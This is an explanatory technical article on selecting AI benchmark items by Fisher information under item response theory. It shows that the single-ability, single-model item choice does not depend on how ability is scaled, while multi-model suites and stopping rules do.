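# Choosing evaluation items by Fisher information: does the chosen suite depend on how capabilities are parameterised?

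## Ability, test items and Fisher information

An evaluation of an AI system usually consists of many questions or tasks, called items, each graded pass or fail, and the score is the share of passes. A suite is a set of items that an evaluator chooses from a larger pool. One increasingly common method, which draws on statistics and educational testing, is to choose the items with the most Fisher information about a system's ability. Ability is a number that represents how capable the system is and accounts for its whole pattern of answers. Fisher information measures how precisely the answer to an item lets evaluators estimate that number. The scale for ability is partly a convention, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, and an item's Fisher information changes when the scale does.

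### Why evaluators pick a subset

The main reason is cost. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compiles the price of one pass through several agentic benchmarks, in which a model works on each task over many steps using tools. In June 2026, the 500 software tasks of SWE-bench Verified cost between $715 and $935 for each of three frontier models, and SWE-bench Multimodal cost as much as $2,270. A team tuning an agent pays this again for every change it tests. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares agents on nine benchmarks, cost roughly $40,000 for only one run of each configuration, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026). For safety evaluations, *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) estimates that running current suites in full takes on the order of 100,000 responses, most of which hardly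 help to rank the models.

*Evaluating More with Less* (2026) gives the cost of running SWE-bench Verified as about $225 in full (the median over 13 agents) and $41 to $80 for a fifth of the tasks. A random fifth would also save money, so the reason to choose items carefully is that they should measure a model more precisely than the same number of random ones. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) report a large effect of this kind on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Their method used one-fiftieth as many items as random sampling, yet it predicted models' ranks on a related benchmark better, and its results fluctuated less from one training checkpoint to the next.

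Their method is an adaptive test, which picks each item based on the model's earlier answers. A fixed suite instead gives every model the same items. Spagliardi and colleagues built both kinds for six safety benchmarks, and their fixed suites cut the cost by 80 to 99.8% while keeping the ranking of models close to the original.

### A latent ability and the 2PL model

Nobody observes ability directly, which is why psychometricians call it latent. An evaluator sees passes and fails and infers a number that would make sense of them. This requires a response model, that is, a formula linking ability to the chance of passing each item. Birnbaum (1968), in *Some Latent Trait Models*, worked out the mathematics of the one that AI evaluators now use most, the two-parameter logistic or 2PL model:

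P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

P is the probability that a system passes an item, and θ (theta) is the system's ability. Each item has a difficulty b, the ability at which a pass and a fail are equally likely, and a discrimination a, which determines how steeply P rises with ability around b.

If an item has a = 2 and b = 1, a system with ability 0 passes it 12% of the time, a system with ability 1 half the time, and a system with ability 2 about 88% of the time. If a were close to zero, all three would have nearly the same chance of passing, and the item would be almost useless for telling them apart. Hofmann and colleagues found that many such items in existing benchmarks have wrong answer keys.

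Evaluators estimate a and b from the answers of a cohort of AI models that have already taken the items. Hofmann and colleagues used 102 language models, and Spagliardi and colleagues used cohorts of 29 to 82. With most methods, evaluators then treat the estimates as exact, which is optimistic for cohorts of this size. The standard formulas for information do not account for the resulting error.

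### How much one answer reveals

Write u = 1 for a pass and u = 0 for a fail. The logarithm of the probability of the observed answer is

ℓ(θ) = u·log P + (1 − u)·log(1 − P).

The slope of ℓ shows how quickly the observed answer becomes more likely as θ rises. Since the logistic curve has slope dP/dθ = aP(1 − P), the slope of ℓ works out as

dℓ/dθ = u·a(1 − P) − (1 − u)·aP = a(u − P).

A pass on an item that the system was expected to fail gives a large positive slope, and a pass on an easy item gives one close to zero. On average the slope is zero, because u has average P. Fisher information is the variance of this slope. A pass/fail outcome has variance P(1 − P), and multiplying a variable by a multiplies its variance by a², so

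I(θ) = a²P(1 − P).

The factor P(1 − P) is largest when P = 1/2, so an item is most informative, with I = a²/4, for a system whose ability equals the item's difficulty. For the item with a = 2 and b = 1, the information is 1 at θ = 1, 0.42 at θ = 2 and only 0.07 at θ = 3. At θ = 3 the system has a 98% chance of passing, so a pass reveals very little about its ability.

The best items for one system can therefore be poor for another. Hofmann and colleagues simulated a training run on HellaSwag, a benchmark of commonsense reasoning, by raising ability from −7 to +7, and the most informative items shifted from very easy to very hard. Ndzomga's cruder rule keeps only the tasks that 30 to 70% of past agents passed, because p(1 − p) peaks at one half. This removes 44 to 70% of the tasks. The rule in effect assumes that every task has the same discrimination, and it uses a group's pass rate as the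 estimate of each agent's chance of passing.

### Adding items, and what the total means

Information adds up over items if the answers satisfy local independence. This assumption, as Birnbaum explains it, means that among systems of equal ability, those that passed the first item are no more likely than the others to pass the second. The probability of a whole set of answers is then the product of the separate probabilities. Its logarithm is a sum, the slopes are independent, and the variances of independent quantities add:

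I_suite(θ) = I₁(θ) + I₂(θ) + … + I_n(θ).

Real tasks probably violate this a little. Two bugs from the same code repository may share a quirk that an agent either understands or does not, in which case the second answer adds less information than the formula implies.

The Cramér–Rao bound states that an unbiased estimate of θ has a variance of at least 1/I, where I is the total information. Its standard error is therefore at least 1/√I, and the usual maximum-likelihood estimate comes close to that limit when there are many items. Twenty-five items with a = 2 and b = 1 give a total information of 25 for a system at θ = 1, so the standard error is at least 0.2. For a system at θ = 3, the same items give a total of 1.8 and a standard error of at least 0.75. Measuring the second system as precisely as the first would take about 354 such items, so matching items to ability can greatly reduce the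 number needed.

In practice the bound serves as an approximation. Spagliardi and colleagues, like Hofmann and colleagues, estimate ability with a method that pulls the result towards a prior guess, so their estimates are not strictly unbiased. Spagliardi and colleagues still use 1/√I for the standard error, as is common.

### Several abilities

Some items call on more than one ability, as when a task needs both coding skill and careful reading of a long specification. Mulder and van der Linden (2009), in *Multidimensional Adaptive Testing with Optimal Design Criteria for Item Selection*, use a response model for this case which, leaving out its allowance for lucky guesses, is

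P = σ(a·θ − b).

Now θ is a list of abilities, a is a list of discriminations with one entry for each ability, and a·θ = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … is their weighted sum. (The number b no longer sits on the ability scale, as it did with one ability.) The same derivation as before gives a slope of (u − P)a, which is a list too. In place of a single variance there is a matrix of variances and covariances:

M = g·aaᵀ, with g = P(1 − P).

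The entry of aaᵀ in row k and column l is the product of a_k and a_l.

A single item cannot separate two abilities. If a = (1, 0.5), a system with abilities (1, 0) and a system with abilities (0, 2) have the same weighted sum and therefore the same chance of a pass, so repeating the item would never show a difference between them. Correspondingly, the matrix aaᵀ has rank one. Its rows are (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.25), and because the second is half the first, the matrix has no inverse. The bound on error requires an inverse, since with several abilities M⁻¹ replaces 1/I, and the diagonal of M⁻¹ holds the smallest variances that unbiased estimates of the separate abilities can have.

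A second item with a different balance of discriminations fixes this. Suppose it has a = (0.5, 1), and suppose the system has an even chance of answering each item correctly, so that g = 0.25 for both. Information matrices add over items as single numbers do, and the sum has rows (0.3125, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.3125). Both diagonal entries of its inverse are about 8.9, so each ability has a standard error of about 3. These errors are finite but very large, as expected from only two answers.

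Language-model evaluations have so far tended to use statistical models with a single ability. Hofmann and colleagues tried models with several abilities and got worse results than with one ability per benchmark.

### Relabelling ability

A reparameterisation replaces each ability θ by a new label φ = h(θ), where h is a smooth one-to-one function with a smooth inverse. When there is only one ability, h is also increasing, so that a higher value still means more able. An item with pass probability P(θ) now has the curve P*(φ) = P(h⁻¹(φ)). Each system therefore has the same chance of passing each item under both labellings, so no set of answers could be evidence for one over the other.

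The history of testing contains a good example. Set a = 1 for all items and write φ = e^θ and β = e^b. The 2PL formula turns into

P = φ/(φ + β),

which, as Birnbaum points out, is the form in which the Danish statistician Georg Rasch published a model of his own in 1960. On this scale the odds of a pass are φ/β, so doubling φ doubles the odds. Nothing else distinguishes it from the logistic version with equal discriminations.

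Unlike relabelling ability, changing the response model changes the hypothesis about the data. The probit model, for instance, replaces σ in the 2PL model with the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. Atkinson and Woods (2015), in *Designs for Generalized Linear Models*, list it together with the complementary log-log model, which does not treat passes and fails symmetrically, and each has its own formula for information. We can compare the models' predictions without reference to ability by eliminating θ between two items. Under the 2PL model, the log-odds of passing an item with a = 1 and b = 0 equal half the log-odds of passing an item with a = 2 and b = 1, plus 1. Systems that pass the harder item half the time should therefore pass the easier one 73% of the time. Relabelling ability does not change this prediction, but the probit model implies a slightly different relation between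 the same two items. The difference may be hard to detect, since Birnbaum notes that the logistic and normal curves differ by less than 0.01 everywhere once the scale is stretched by a factor of 1.7, but enough answers would distinguish the two models.

### How information changes with the label

The rule follows from the chain rule of calculus. The slope of ℓ with respect to φ is its slope with respect to θ multiplied by dθ/dφ. At a given ability that multiplier is a fixed number, so it enters the variance squared:

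I_φ = I_θ·(dθ/dφ)².

If φ = 10θ + 100, then dθ/dφ = 0.1 and all information is divided by 100. The standard error is multiplied by 10 because a unit of φ is a tenth the size of a unit of θ. If φ = e^θ, then dθ/dφ = 1/φ, which varies along the scale. For the item with a = 2 and b = 1, the two scales compare as follows.

| θ | φ = e^θ | Pass probability | Information on θ | Information on φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
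| −1 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 7.39 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.008 |
| 3 | 20.09 | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.0002 |

The item is most informative for a system of ability 1 on the θ scale, but on the φ scale it is more informative the weaker the system, even though the pass probability in each row is the same on both scales. This is because weak systems all lie close to φ = 0, so an error that is large in θ is small in φ.

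For several abilities, J denotes the matrix of derivatives ∂θ/∂φ, with one row for each old ability and one column for each new one. The list of slopes gets multiplied by Jᵀ, and the information matrix becomes

M_φ = JᵀM_θJ.

If the first ability is measured in units a tenth the size and the second is left unchanged, the Fisher information matrix in the two-item example has rows (0.003125, 0.025) and (0.025, 0.3125). The diagonal entries were equal before and now differ by a factor of 100, which is enough to change which items some selection methods choose.

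### What the answers settle about the scale

Even within the 2PL model, an evaluator has to fix the origin and unit of the ability scale by convention. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes no pass probability, and neither does doubling all of them while halving every discrimination. A common choice is to give ability a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in some reference population. With several abilities, the evaluator must also choose the axes. An evaluator can describe the same systems by coding and reading ability or by the sum and difference of the two, and the item formula keeps the same form with new discriminations. Mulder and van der Linden therefore require restrictions that fix the scale, origin and orientation of the ability space before estimation.

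Under the 2PL model, the data determine the relative spacing of abilities, such as whether the step from 0 to 1 is as large as the step from 1 to 2. They do so only because the model requires each item's curve to be logistic in θ. Someone who prefers e^θ can describe the same answers equally well with curves of another shape. Birnbaum writes of an "essentially conventional element" in the scale. For a single item, any rising curve will do, because choosing the curve defines the scale. Once that choice is made, the shape of every other item's curve is an empirical question. Data can therefore support the claim that some scale makes all the curves logistic, but they cannot show that this scale is the right one for reporting capability.

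Lord (1974) used this freedom in *The 'Ability' Scale in Item Characteristic Curve Theory*. Harder items tended to have higher discrimination in six sets of test data, and Lord removed the correlation by transforming the ability scale. In a recent example from AI, Spagliardi and colleagues found that models with safety scores of 0.957 and 0.999 on a set of adversarial dialogues from Anthropic could lie nearly five units apart in latent ability, although the standard deviation of the whole cohort was on the order of one. The second model did score higher, but the size of the gap owes much to the logistic curve, which stretches differences near the ceiling.

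### From a matrix to a single number

With one ability, the most informative suite is the one with the largest I. With several abilities, the information is a matrix, and matrices are harder to rank. One suite may measure coding better and another reading, in which case neither matrix is larger in every respect. Sagnol (2014) explains in *Lecture #6 Notes Summary* that the evaluator needs a criterion that reduces each matrix to one number. Four such criteria matter most here, and they are easier to understand geometrically. The plausible values of the abilities form an ellipsoid around the estimate, and more information makes the ellipsoid smaller.

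- D-optimality maximises the determinant of M, which minimises the volume of the ellipsoid.
- A-optimality minimises the trace of M⁻¹, the sum of its diagonal entries, and so minimises the sum of the variances of the estimated abilities.
- E-optimality maximises the smallest eigenvalue of M. This shortens the longest axis of the ellipsoid, the direction in which the estimate is worst.
- The trace-of-information criterion maximises the trace of M itself.

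The phrase "trace criterion" can mean either A-optimality or the trace-of-information criterion, and the literature does not always make clear which. Chalmers (2016), in *Generating Adaptive and Non-Adaptive Test Interfaces for Multidimensional Item Response Theory Applications*, calls them the A-rule and the T-rule. Mulder and van der Linden introduce A-optimality as the trace of "an information matrix or a covariance matrix", although the version they analyse minimises variances. With one ability, the two criteria choose the same items, because maximising I also minimises 1/I. With two abilities, they can disagree sharply. Suppose every item has an even chance of a pass. A pair of items with discriminations (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) then has an information matrix with trace 0.625. Two copies of the first item have the same trace, so the trace-of-information criterion rates the pairs as equally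 good. A-optimality would reject the two copies because they cannot separate the abilities.

Suppose two evaluators have the same pool of items and the same answers from the same cohort. They agree on the probability that any system passes any item, and they use the same criterion and budget. One records ability as θ and the other as φ = h(θ). Will they choose the same suite?

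## One model and one ability: choosing the most informative item

If the suite is for one system and the response model has one ability, the two evaluators will choose the same items. Let θ₀ be the ability at which they calculate information (the evaluation point), and let φ₀ = h(θ₀) be the label of the same ability on the second scale. By the chain rule, every item j in the pool satisfies

I_φ,j(φ₀) = c·I_θ,j(θ₀), where c = (dθ/dφ)² at φ₀.

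The factor c depends on the ability but not on the item. It is positive, because a smooth one-to-one relabelling with a smooth inverse never has a slope of zero. Multiplying every item's information by the same positive factor leaves the items' order unchanged, so the most informative item on θ is also the most informative on φ. The total information of each possible suite is multiplied by the same factor, so the best suite of 20 items, or the best suite for $50 when items differ in price, is also the same.

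For a system at θ = 1, an item with a = 2 and b = 1 has information 1.00, one with a = 1.5 and b = 0.5 has 0.49, and one with a = 3 and b = 2 has 0.41. On the scale φ = e^θ the three values are 0.135, 0.066 and 0.055, so the order is the same. The argument also holds without logistic curves, including for items with an allowance for guessing and items with graded scores, as long as the probabilities of the possible scores vary smoothly with ability.

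### Relative efficiency

The psychometrician Frederic Lord stated the result for whole tests. The relative efficiency of test Y with respect to test X, at a given ability, is the ratio of their information, I_Y/I_X. If the ratio is 2, test X would need twice as many items of the same kind to measure a system of that ability as precisely as Y does. A change of scale multiplies both I_Y and I_X by c, so the ratio stays the same.

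Lord (1974), in *The Relative Efficiency of Two Tests as a Function of Ability Level*, gave a formula for this ratio that does not mention ability at all. It uses only the tests' standard errors of measurement and the distributions of true scores, a true score being the number of items that a test-taker would pass on average. The reason is fairly simple. The information in a number-correct score is the squared slope of the true score against ability, divided by the error variance. Write ξ for the true score on X and η for the true score on Y. In the ratio, the two slopes against ability combine into dη/dξ, the slope of one true score against the other. If p and q are the densities of the true scores in a population, then dη/dξ = p(ξ)/q(η), because both scores put the same people in the same order. Hence

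I_Y/I_X = (p(ξ)/q(η))² · σ_X²/σ_Y²,

where σ_X and σ_Y are the standard errors of the two scores. An evaluator could in principle calculate this without ever choosing an ability scale.

In the appendices to a textbook on response models, de Ayala compares the total information from five mathematics items under the 2PL model with their total under a simpler model that gives all items the same discrimination. On the scale e^θ, both information curves are highest at the bottom of the scale rather than in the middle, but the ratio between them is the same as on the θ scale for every test-taker. The published item parameters give a ratio of about 1.14 at θ = 0 and 0.90 at θ = 1.

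### The ability at which an item is most informative

No item has a natural target, a level of ability at which it measures best, because comparing its information at two abilities involves two different values of c.

Consider an item with a = 4 and b = 1. On θ its information is 16P(1 − P), which peaks at θ = 1, where P = 0.5. On φ = e^θ, the information is a²P(1 − P)e^(−2θ). The slope of its logarithm with respect to θ is a(1 − 2P) − 2, which is zero when

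P = 1/2 − 1/a.

With a = 4, the peak is therefore at P = 0.25, or θ ≈ 0.73. Moving from θ = 1 to θ = 0.73 lowers the information on θ from 4 to 3 and raises the information on φ from 0.54 to 0.70. If a is 2 or less, the formula gives no pass probability above zero, and the information on φ keeps rising as ability falls. All five of de Ayala's items have discriminations below 2, which is why their information curves for φ have no peak.

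Other scales move the peak. On φ = −e^(−θ), which also increases with ability, the item with a = 4 is most informative at P = 0.75. An evaluator can put the peak at any pass probability between 0 and 1 by choosing a suitable exponential scale. On the scale φ = 2·arcsin(√P), this item has information 1 for every system.

The next table shows the difference between the true claim and the false one, using three items with a = 2 and difficulties 0, 1 and 2.

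| System's ability | On θ: b = 0 | On θ: b = 1 | On θ: b = 2 | On e^θ: b = 0 | On e^θ: b = 1 | On e^θ: b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| θ = 1 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.057 | 0.135 | 0.057 |
| θ = 2 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.0013 | 0.0077 | 0.018 |

In each row, which compares items for one system, the same item is most informative on both scales. The two scales give different results down a column, which compares systems for one item. For example, the hardest item is most informative for the strongest system on θ, but for the weakest on e^θ.

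A statement such as "this item suits strong models" is therefore ambiguous. It may mean that the item is more informative than the alternatives for strong models, which is true or false regardless of scale. It may instead mean that the item is more informative about strong models than about weak ones, which depends on the choice of scale. Hofmann and colleagues observe that information is highest where θ = b and infer that adaptive selection will give easier items to weaker models and harder items to stronger ones. The observation holds on θ but not on every other scale. The conclusion still holds, because among items of equal discrimination, the most informative one for a given system is always the one it has an even chance of passing.

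### The adaptive loop

An adaptive test solves the one-system problem again and again:

1. Estimate the system's ability from its answers so far, beginning with a conventional starting value.
2. Calculate the information of every unused item at that estimate, and select the highest.
3. Administer the item and grade the answer.
4. Update the estimate, and return to step 2 unless the budget has run out or the estimate is precise enough.

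Given the current estimate, relabelling ability cannot change the outcome of step 2. (The estimate itself may depend on the scale.)

Fluid Benchmarking, the version by Hofmann and colleagues, uses a fixed-length test. Every system gets the same first item, and then a pass tends to lead to a harder item and a fail to an easier one. Hofmann and colleagues tried it on six benchmarks, using 61 to 94 released training checkpoints from each of six language models. They also ran two simpler procedures on random items, one reporting accuracy and the other an estimate of ability, to find out which part of the method helped.

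With 50 items, predictions of a checkpoint's rank on a related benchmark were off by an average of 15.2 places using accuracy, 11.1 using ability estimated from random items, and 8.8 using the adaptive test. With 500 items, the errors were 9.1, 8.4 and 8.3, so choosing items adaptively predicted ranks barely better than choosing them at random. Adaptive choice still reduced noise, which Hofmann and colleagues measure by adding up the sizes of the score changes from one checkpoint to the next and dividing by the net change over training. At 500 items, this measure was 10.9 for ability estimated from random items and 4.9 for the adaptive test.

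A nonlinear increasing relabelling of the scale preserves ranks but changes this measure of noise, because it stretches some steps more than others. Random and adaptive items can be compared fairly because both use θ. Comparing either with accuracy, which scored 10.2, compares the scales as well as the methods.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, built ATLAS, an adaptive test of variable length. Their response model adds a third item parameter, the chance that a very weak system passes the item by guessing. ATLAS starts at θ = 0 with the item whose difficulty is nearest to zero. It then chooses at random among the five most informative items, to avoid overusing a few items. It stops when the calculated standard error falls to a threshold, but always uses at least 30 items and at most 500.

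For HellaSwag, Li and colleagues estimated the parameters of 5,600 items from the answers of 3,467 models, then tested ATLAS on 386 other models. They measured error as the average distance between each ability estimate and the estimate from all 5,600 items. They also used each ability estimate to predict the model's accuracy on the whole benchmark. They compared ATLAS with 100 random items and with fixed subsets from two earlier projects, tinyBenchmarks and metabench. The table gives the HellaSwag results for a threshold of 0.1.

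| Method | Items | Error in ability | Error in predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 41 | 0.157 | 0.020 |
| Random items | 100 | 0.240 | 0.024 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 97 | 0.198 | 0.019 |
| metabench, primary subset | 93 | 0.514 | 0.050 |
| metabench, secondary subset | 58 | 1.570 | 0.115 |

ATLAS estimates ability with clearly less error than tinyBenchmarks but predicts accuracy no better, although it uses fewer than half as many items. Error in ability is measured on the θ scale, which stretches differences near the top and bottom of the accuracy range. The results also vary by benchmark. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, ATLAS used 70 items and had the same error in ability as 100 random items (0.150), but a larger error in predicted accuracy (0.039 against 0.026).

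Two details of ATLAS depend on the scale, although its main selection rule does not. One is the rule for the first item, which picks the item whose difficulty is nearest to the starting point, θ = 0. Distances change with the scale, so this rule can pick different items on different scales. For example, a difficulty of 0.45 is nearer to the starting point than −0.50 is on θ, but −0.50 is nearer on e^θ. This hardly matters with thousands of items, because some item will lie very close to the starting point.

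The choice of scale matters more for the stopping rule. A standard error of 0.1 on θ becomes about 0.74 on e^θ for a system at θ = 2 and 0.014 for one at θ = −2. An evaluator who required 0.1 on e^θ would give strong systems much longer tests and weak systems shorter ones, within the limits on test length. For a given sequence of estimates, the items would come in the same order, but the number of items would change. Setting a threshold on the standard error means deciding which differences in ability are worth resolving, so evaluators should state which scale they used.

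### Changing the response model instead

Changing the response model, unlike relabelling ability, can change which item is selected even at a fixed ability. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) provides a test of this because it extends the adaptive loop to tasks scored anywhere between 0 and 1, for example by the overlap between a model's summary and a reference summary.

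They assume that a score follows a normal distribution with mean μ = σ(θ − b) and variance μ(1 − μ)/a², where all items in a dataset share the same a. Ability affects both the mean and the variance, and both therefore carry information:

I(θ) = a²μ(1 − μ) + (1 − 2μ)²/2.

The first term comes from the mean and has the same form as the 2PL formula. The second comes from the variance and is zero for an item with an expected score of 0.5. It is largest for items with expected scores close to 0 or 1, where the spread of scores changes fastest in proportion to its size. Since (1 − 2μ)² = 1 − 4μ(1 − μ), the whole expression equals (a² − 2)μ(1 − μ) + 1/2. If a exceeds √2, about 1.41, items with an expected score of 0.5 are the most informative with or without the variance term. If a is below √2, including the variance term reverses the order and makes those items the least informative. At a = 1.39,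 an item with μ = 0.5 has information 0.483 and one with μ = 0.9 has 0.494, whereas the mean term alone gives 0.483 and 0.174.

Balkır and colleagues normally use the mean term alone, which ignores any information the variance carries about ability. They then reran their experiment with the full formula on nine combinations of dataset and scoring metric. In the eight combinations with a above √2, the loop administered the same items with either formula. In the ninth, a task of finding personal information in documents, a averaged 1.39. The two sets of items for that task had an average overlap of 0.45 (shared items as a fraction of all items in either set), and the final rankings agreed in 52% of runs.

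The fuller formula also lowered the rank correlation with the results of complete testing from 0.673 to 0.377, where 1 is perfect agreement. The real variances in this dataset did not follow the assumed pattern at all closely, so the extra information was probably in large part an artefact of the assumption. A change of ability scale could not have produced any of this, because it multiplies both terms by the same c and leaves each version's ordering of the items unchanged.

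The study's broader results mostly support adaptive selection. With about 2% of the items, the average rank correlation was 0.75 for the adaptive method, 0.71 for a fixed subset of discriminating items and 0.62 for random items. On the personal-information task, however, both simpler methods beat the adaptive one.

### Where the proof stops applying

The proof assumes a single ability. With several abilities, there is generally no single factor c, and some criteria may rank the suites differently after a relabelling.

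It also assumes a single evaluation point. Choosing a suite for many systems means adding up information at many abilities, each with its own c. The same problem can arise in an adaptive procedure when several systems share one budget. Among the systems whose ranking is still uncertain, Balkır and colleagues give the next item to the one with the largest SE²/((n + 1) × cost), where SE is the standard error of the system's ability and n is the number of items it has already taken. Suppose two such systems have taken equally many items at equal cost, one at θ = 0 with a standard error of 0.50 and the other at θ = 1 with 0.45. The weaker system gets the next item. If ability is expressed as e^θ instead, the standard errors are 0.50 and about 1.22, so the stronger system gets it. The scale therefore affects which system is tested next, even though the best item for each system stays the same.

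Finally, the evaluators must use the same item curves, whether known or estimated. If one of them refits the data with curves that are logistic in φ, that evaluator is using a new response model and may select different items. Even when they share the curves, estimation errors may lead them both to the wrong items. Information grows with the square of discrimination, so overestimating an item's discrimination by 20% raises its estimated peak information by 44% and makes the item more likely to be selected. ATLAS shows signs of a related problem. If its standard errors of 0.1 were accurate and the errors roughly normal, the average absolute error on HellaSwag would be about 0.08, half of what Li and colleagues found. Some of the gap may come from using different estimation methods for the short and full tests.

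The items must also share one scale. Li and colleagues split the HellaSwag items into 50 groups to make the calculation manageable, fitted each group separately, and then aligned the groups by matching the mean and spread of the same models' abilities across groups. If one group's unit came out 10% too small, the calculated information of all its items would be 19% too low, and ATLAS would miss some items it should have chosen. Hofmann and colleagues describe a harder limit for new systems that are stronger than every model in the cohort. Items that none of those models passed all receive the same maximum difficulty, so the fitted parameters cannot show which would be best for the new system.

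## One fixed suite for many models

A fixed suite has to measure models of very different ability, so the evaluator needs a rule for trading precision on one model against precision on another. The choice of ability scale can affect this trade-off, because changing the scale can multiply Fisher information by different factors for different models.

Spagliardi and colleagues use two such rules to build their fixed suites. Total Fisher adds up an item's information over all the models in a training set and keeps the items with the largest totals. Marginal Fisher builds the suite one item at a time, always adding the item that most reduces the sum of the models' standard errors. Write I(θ_m) for a suite's information about model m on the θ scale, and c_m for the value of (dθ/dφ)² at that model's ability. On the new scale, the two rules work with

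total information = Σ c_m·I(θ_m)

summed error = Σ (1/√c_m)·(1/√I(θ_m)).

On θ itself, every c_m equals 1. On another scale, the models have unequal weights. Where φ stretches differences in ability, standard errors are larger and information is smaller, so a rule that adds up errors gives models there more weight, and a rule that adds up information gives them less.

If only the origin or unit of the scale changes, c is the same for every model, so both rules choose the same suite as before. A nonlinear relabelling matters more the further apart the models are. If φ = e^θ, the total-information weights of two models differ by a factor of 1.5 when the models are 0.2 units apart on θ, and by a factor of 55 when they are 2 units apart.

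### Two models and two items

Suppose one model is at θ = 0 and another at θ = 2. Each has already answered items with a total information of 1 on the θ scale, and the budget allows one more item, which both will take. Item A, with a = 2 and b = 2, suits the stronger model. It adds information of 0.071 for the weaker model and 1.000 for the stronger one. Item B, with a = 1.6 and b = 0, adds 0.640 for the weaker model and 0.096 for the stronger one.

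The table compares three scales. The third, σ(θ), is a model's chance of passing a reference item with a = 1 and b = 0, a simple stand-in for accuracy. The total information includes only what the new item adds, because the earlier answers contribute equally to both options.

| Scale | Rule | Item A | Item B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ | Total information (higher is better) | 1.071 | 0.736 | A |
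| θ | Summed error (lower is better) | 1.674 | 1.736 | A |
| e^θ | Total information | 0.089 | 0.642 | B |
| e^θ | Summed error | 6.191 | 7.838 | A |
| σ(θ) | Total information | 91.8 | 19.0 | A |
| σ(θ) | Summed error | 0.316 | 0.295 | B |

The rules agree on θ, which might reassure an evaluator who tried only that scale. On e^θ, information about the stronger model has a weight of only 0.018, so total information favours the item that suits the weaker one. On σ(θ), a small step in ability changes the value 2.4 times as much at θ = 0 as at θ = 2. The weaker model's error therefore counts for more, so summed error switches to item B.

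For total information, choosing a scale is equivalent to choosing a weight for each model. A smooth increasing function can have any positive slopes at a finite number of points, so if the models all have different abilities, any set of positive weights corresponds to some scale. An evaluator who reports only that the suite "maximises total Fisher information" has not specified the weights.

No scale can make either rule prefer a suite that is less informative about every model. *On the robustness of locally D-optimal designs under parameter uncertainty* (2026) gives a related result for some regression models with one input. In these, the best design puts half the observations at each end of the input's range whatever the parameters are, so it is also best under any distribution of the parameters. With test items, one choice is rarely best for every model. Even when two items are equally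 difficult, the one with higher discrimination may be less informative about some models. If both have difficulty b = 0, an item with discrimination a = 2 is more informative than one with a = 1.6 about a model at θ = 0 (1.00 against 0.64), but less informative about a model at θ = 2 (0.07 against 0.10).

### Adding up logarithms

An evaluator can avoid the problem by summing the logarithm of the information about each model:

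Σ log(c_m·I(θ_m)) = Σ log I(θ_m) + Σ log c_m.

The last term does not depend on the suite, so a change of scale raises or lowers every suite's score by the same amount. In the example, item A scores log 1.0707 + log 2 = 0.761, and item B scores log 1.64 + log 1.0963 = 0.587. Both scores are 4 lower on e^θ and about 7.3 higher on σ(θ), and item A leads by 0.175 on every scale.

For this to work, the information from before the new item must change with the scale too. Information from earlier answers does so automatically, but information from a prior guess has to be converted. If one evaluator counts the guess as information 1 on θ and another counts it as information 1 on e^θ, they have made different assumptions about the models and may choose different items.

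Among smooth rules that sum some function f of each model's information I, only the logarithm keeps the trade-offs between models the same under every relabelling. A small increase in a model's information raises the sum at rate f′(I), which becomes c·f′(cI) after a relabelling that multiplies the information by c. The trade-offs stay the same only if these two rates are equal for every c, so f′(I) must be proportional to 1/I, which makes f a logarithm.

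Taking logarithms also assumes that doubling the information about a model is equally valuable however precisely the evaluator has already measured it, since doubling always adds log 2 to the sum. An evaluator may reject this assumption. Suppose a new model has a standard error of 0.5 on θ and an old one has a standard error of 0.1, so the information is 4 for the new model and 100 for the old. One suite would add 4 to the new model's information and reduce its standard error to 0.35. Another would add 110 to the old model's information and reduce its standard error to 0.07. The sum of logarithms is slightly higher for the second suite, because it multiplies the old model's information by 2.1, while the first suite only doubles the new model's. But more precision about the old model would be of little use to an evaluator deciding whether to release the new one.

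This is a good objection, but comparing reductions of 0.15 and 0.03 assumes that a unit of θ matters equally at every level of ability. That may be reasonable in a particular case, but the evaluator then has to defend the choice of scale, since the same reductions would look different on e^θ. A simpler remedy is to give the new model a larger weight. The weighted sum Σ w_m·log I(θ_m) is still invariant as long as each model's weight does not depend on the scale.

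Even with equal weights, the chosen suite depends on the composition of the cohort. Twenty checkpoints of one model together count twenty times as much as a single checkpoint of another, so a cohort full of near-duplicates will shift the suite towards items that are informative near their ability.

Relative efficiency is another invariant way to combine models. *Singular prior distributions in Bayesian D-optimal design for nonlinear models* (Waite, 2015) judges a design by comparing its information at given parameter values with that of the best design for those values. With one ability, this is the suite's information about a model divided by the most that any suite within the budget could provide, so the factor c_m cancels. In the example, item A has efficiencies of 0.65 for the weaker model and 1.00 for the stronger, while item B has 1.00 and 0.55. Item A has both the higher average and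 the higher minimum. Maximising the minimum would suit an evaluator who cares most about the model that the suite measures worst. However, adding an item to the pool can change which suite is chosen, because it can raise the maximum information used for comparison.

### The logarithm in Bayesian design

Statisticians reached the same criterion from a different problem. The best experiment for a nonlinear model depends on the values of unknown parameters. A common solution is to average the logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix over a prior distribution of the parameters. Waite describes this average as the logarithm of a geometric mean. He cites a 1995 review by Chaloner and Verdinelli for the interpretation that maximising it approximately maximises the Shannon information expected from the experiment. With one ability, the determinant is I. If the distribution gives each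 model in a cohort equal probability, the criterion is the sum of logarithms divided by the number of models. The same formula can represent uncertainty about a single model.

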